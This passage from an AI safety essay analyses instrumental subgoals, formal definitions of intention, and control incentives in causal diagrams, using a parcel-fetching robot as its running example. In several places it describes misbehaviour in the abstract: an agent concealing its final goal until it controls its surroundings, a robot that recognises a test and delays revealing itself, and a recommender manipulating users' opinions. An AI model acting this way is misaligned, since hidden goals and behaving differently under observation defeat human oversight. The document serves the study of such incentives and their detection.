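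The argument seems right about early steps, but it doesn't show that an agent could hide its goal to the end, since a thief eventually has to open the cash box. The amount an agent takes can also be evidence of its goal, because a robot that waters plants has no use for ten copies of the key. Late evidence is good enough if people can still stop the agent when they get it. They probably can if the agent is a robot in an office, but not if it is an AI that has already gained control of its surroundings.

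Benson-Tilsen also doubts that goals form a tidy hierarchy. People mine coal to get energy, but they also use energy to mine coal, so each is a subgoal of the other. A farmer needs petroleum both to grow crops and to drive them to market, so we can't assign the work at the oil well to just one goal. If we divide that work, with nine tenths for growing and one tenth for driving, we have given up on sorting actions by the goal they serve. In such cases there may be no single supergoal for an observer to find.

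### Why subgoals might make an agent careful

John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a more hopeful view of subgoals in January 2025. Their main example is about baking a cake.

1. A baker wants a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker has lost nothing.
2. The baker has no cocoa and has to get some. This is only a subgoal, since the cocoa matters only because the cake needs it.
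3. The cake also needs the oven, the eggs and the milk. If the baker ruins any of them while getting the cocoa, the cocoa may be useless.

Unlike a final goal, a subgoal comes with an unstated condition that the agent must not spoil the plan's other subgoals. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an agent built only from instrumental goals might therefore keep its effects tidy and easy to understand. Tidy effects protect the rest of the plan, and clear ones help whoever carries it out see what the agent has done.

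The robot example shows how strong this protection would be. Suppose the short cut past the pane saves six minutes, and replacing a broken pane would take sixty. If fetching the parcel is the robot's final goal, it takes the short cut. If fetching the parcel is one step in a larger plan that needs the pane with probability p, breaking the pane adds an average of 60p minutes to the plan, so the robot should go round whenever p is above 0.1.

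Like the future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues, the proposal protects what later work will need. It also shares that method's weakness of not protecting things the plan doesn't need, such as the widowed spouse's bath water or the person stuck in the lift.

The condition may also protect the wrong things. Most plans go better if the agent has the key and nobody switches it off, so an agent that avoids spoiling its other subgoals will also protect these advantages. Bostrom's argument about useful subgoals therefore applies to this agent as much as to a careless one.

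It is also unclear what an agent with no final goal would do when two subgoals conflict. The baker can resolve a conflict by asking which subgoal matters more for the cake. Without a final goal, the designer has to supply some other standard, such as usefulness for a wide range of plans, and then choose which plans to include. The designer of an attainable utility penalty has to make the same kind of choice about which auxiliary goals to use.

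In people and organisations, subgoals often stay subordinate to the final goal because something supervises them. Suppose the robot sends a helper for the key and then finds the room unlocked. It can call off the search only if the helper obeys, and a helper that treats the key as its own final goal will keep looking. Subgoals can also outlast their purpose, as when someone saves for a house, buys it, and keeps saving out of habit. An agent that starts with only instrumental goals may therefore end up pursuing some of them as final goals.

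Even if the proposal works, tidy steps may make an agent's purpose harder to see. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent may want to arrange its routine work so that the work is unlikely to interfere with any of its larger goals. The agent then doesn't need to check each step against those goals, so the steps reveal less about them. An observer who sees the robot handle the key carefully and put everything back can't tell whether the robot has no final goal or has one it hasn't yet acted on.

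### Would the agent have acted anyway?

An observer can learn more by asking what the agent would do if an effect were certain to happen whatever it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. An agent intends an effect of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that effect was guaranteed.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will do so, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

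Suppose our robot earns 20 points for the parcel, loses 1 for each minute it takes, and loses nothing for breaking the pane. It spends one minute opening the door and three more on the short cut, where it knocks over the pane, so it scores 20 − 4 = 16. Going round the pane would take ten minutes in all and score 10.

| Effect that will happen anyway | Best other plan | Its score | Does the robot intend the effect? |
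|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens | Take the short cut without opening the door first | 20 − 3 = 17 | Yes, since 17 is at least 16 |
| The pane breaks | Open the door and go round the pane | 20 − 10 = 10 | No, since 10 is less than 16 |

Opening the door is therefore a means, and breaking the pane is a side effect. Whether the breaking is a side effect depends on why the pane breaks. If the pane blocks the short cut and the robot spends one of its four minutes smashing it, then with a pane that was going to break anyway, the robot would save that minute and score 17. In this case the robot intends to break the pane, although the floor ends up covered in glass in both cases.

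Ward and colleagues write the test as a comparison of average scores:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

Here π is the agent's actual plan, π′ is an alternative plan, U is the agent's score, and Y is the set of effects that we guarantee. Y may contain several effects because an agent can act for several reasons, none of which is enough on its own. For example, Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and she might keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The test requires Y to be as small as possible. Otherwise we could add any side effect to Y, such as the newsletter that Alice receives after her donation.

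Under this definition, what an agent intends also depends on its beliefs and circumstances. An agent can't intend an effect it believes it can't influence. If a colleague opens the door on some mornings whatever the robot does, the robot's intention to have the door open applies only to the other mornings.

The result can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose the robot's only alternative is to stand still, which scores 0. Guaranteeing the parcel would then give it 20 points, but guaranteeing an open door wouldn't help. The smallest set Y therefore contains only the parcel, so the test no longer counts the open door as intended, although the robot needed it.

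*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a second version of intention that avoids this problem in our example. It takes an advantage away from the actual plan, whereas the first version gives one to the alternative plan. If the robot follows its plan but the door stays closed, as it would if the robot stood still, the robot spends four minutes without getting the parcel and scores −4. This is no better than standing still, so the open door counts as intended. If the pane stays whole, the robot still scores 16, so the broken pane does not count as intended.

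No definition of intention is generally accepted. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an older tradition defines it through goals that an agent keeps pursuing over time, and a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell". The test by Ward and colleagues may not cover everything people mean by intention, but it is useful here because it gives a clear way to separate means from side effects.

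### Changing the situation and watching

We often don't know an agent's score or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. In this version, we guarantee an effect and see whether the agent changes its plan. If we prop the door open, the robot walks through without stopping to open it. If we break the pane in advance, the robot takes the same short cut as before. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent chooses the best plan in every situation and changes its plan only when it gains by doing so.

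They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end. It still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so reaching the coin was not its reason for running. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

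They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" and that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. By the definition, getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended step.

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had intended to give the user that knowledge. But the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating or put more weight on avoiding harm. With a language model, it is hard to guarantee an effect without also changing the information the model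 has about the situation. These conversations illustrate the method but don't show how often it gives the right answer.

The test can partly answer Benson-Tilsen's argument, because an observer who changes the situation can learn more than one who only watches. If we water the plants ourselves and the robot still takes the key, watering the plants was not its only reason for taking it. Giving the robot the key in advance doesn't help, because an honest robot and a thief would both skip the step of taking it. The observer also has to guess which final goal to test, and a robot that recognised the test could leave the key alone until later.

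Inferences from behaviour also have limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour alone can predict its behaviour in new surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the usual methods for inferring goals assume that an agent chooses the best action, or at least errs randomly in a known pattern. Neither assumption is likely to hold for agents based on language models.

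We can often guess an animal's goals well enough to infer its beliefs. If a dog goes to the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there, because we know that dogs want food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. It suggests that agents that act through software may be easier to study than chatbots, because their actions can contradict what they say.

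### Control incentives in causal diagrams

Designers can sometimes find an agent's likely means before they run it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its score. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a way for it to change its score. For every best plan,

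E[U, with X as it would be under another decision] ≠ E[U]

By the same calculation as for Carey's version of intention, our robot has a control incentive on the door but none on the pane.

The diagram gives a quick check. A control incentive is possible only if we can follow the arrows from the decision to the variable and on to the score. For our robot, there is such a path through the door:

decision → door open → parcel → score

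An arrow also runs from the decision to the broken pane, but no arrow leads from there to the score.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain why both halves of the path matter, from the decision to a variable and from that variable to the goal. A lecturer who wants good test results would benefit from healthy students but can't control who falls ill. The lecturer can, however, influence attendance by deciding whether to put a lecture online, and attendance affects the results. The lecturer therefore has a control incentive on attendance but not on illness.

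Ward and colleagues prove that the same paths show which effects an agent could intend. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the incentive exists depends on the numerical values in the model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is and that the designer has to know the causal relationships in advance.

Carey points out that penalising an agent for its effect on a variable gives it a reason to control that variable. Suppose our robot loses 10 points if the pane breaks. The short cut then scores 6 and the longer route scores 10, so the robot goes round. If the pane were certain to stay whole on either route, the robot would take the short cut and score 16. It therefore intends to keep the pane whole when it goes round. The designer wanted this, but the same incentive can lead an agent to interfere with changes other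 people make when the penalty uses a poor baseline.

### Means and side effects can both be lasting

The test sorts effects by their role in the agent's plan, and this doesn't determine how long they last.

| | Over by the evening | Still there the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Cutting the power to release an electric lock, then restoring it | Smashing a pane that blocks the way |
| Side effect | Letting cold air into the corridor | Knocking over a pane beside the route |

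It also does not show which effects are harmful. When the robot cuts the power, the person stuck in the lift and the cold air are both side effects.

We can include time in the diagram by specifying a time for each variable. Suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel. "Door open at noon" is a means because it leads to the parcel, while "door open at 9 p.m." is a side effect because it leads to nothing the robot needs. A penalty on side effects alone would therefore give the robot a reason to close the door afterwards, much as in the causal approach of Lindner and colleagues.

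Carey proposes a measure that includes both means and side effects. An agent has an *impact incentive* on a variable if every best plan moves it more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline plan, at least in some circumstances. Our original robot, which is not penalized for breaking the pane, has an impact incentive on both the door and the pane. To use this measure, we must again choose a distance, a baseline and a date, which the test of intention does not settle.

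Exempting means would also be a mistake in some cases. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The system could raise its score by changing users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict, which the designers want to prevent. They could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing opinions would not affect the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach for parts of the world that the designer considers delicate.

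Carey notes that opinions may still drift as a side effect of the recommendations. He considers this approach suitable when the concern is deliberate manipulation, and an impact penalty more suitable when the designer wants to prevent the change whatever its cause. The false fire alarm calls for the first approach because the robot clears the corridor by making people believe there is a fire. Their false belief is a means, so a penalty on side effects alone would not apply to it.
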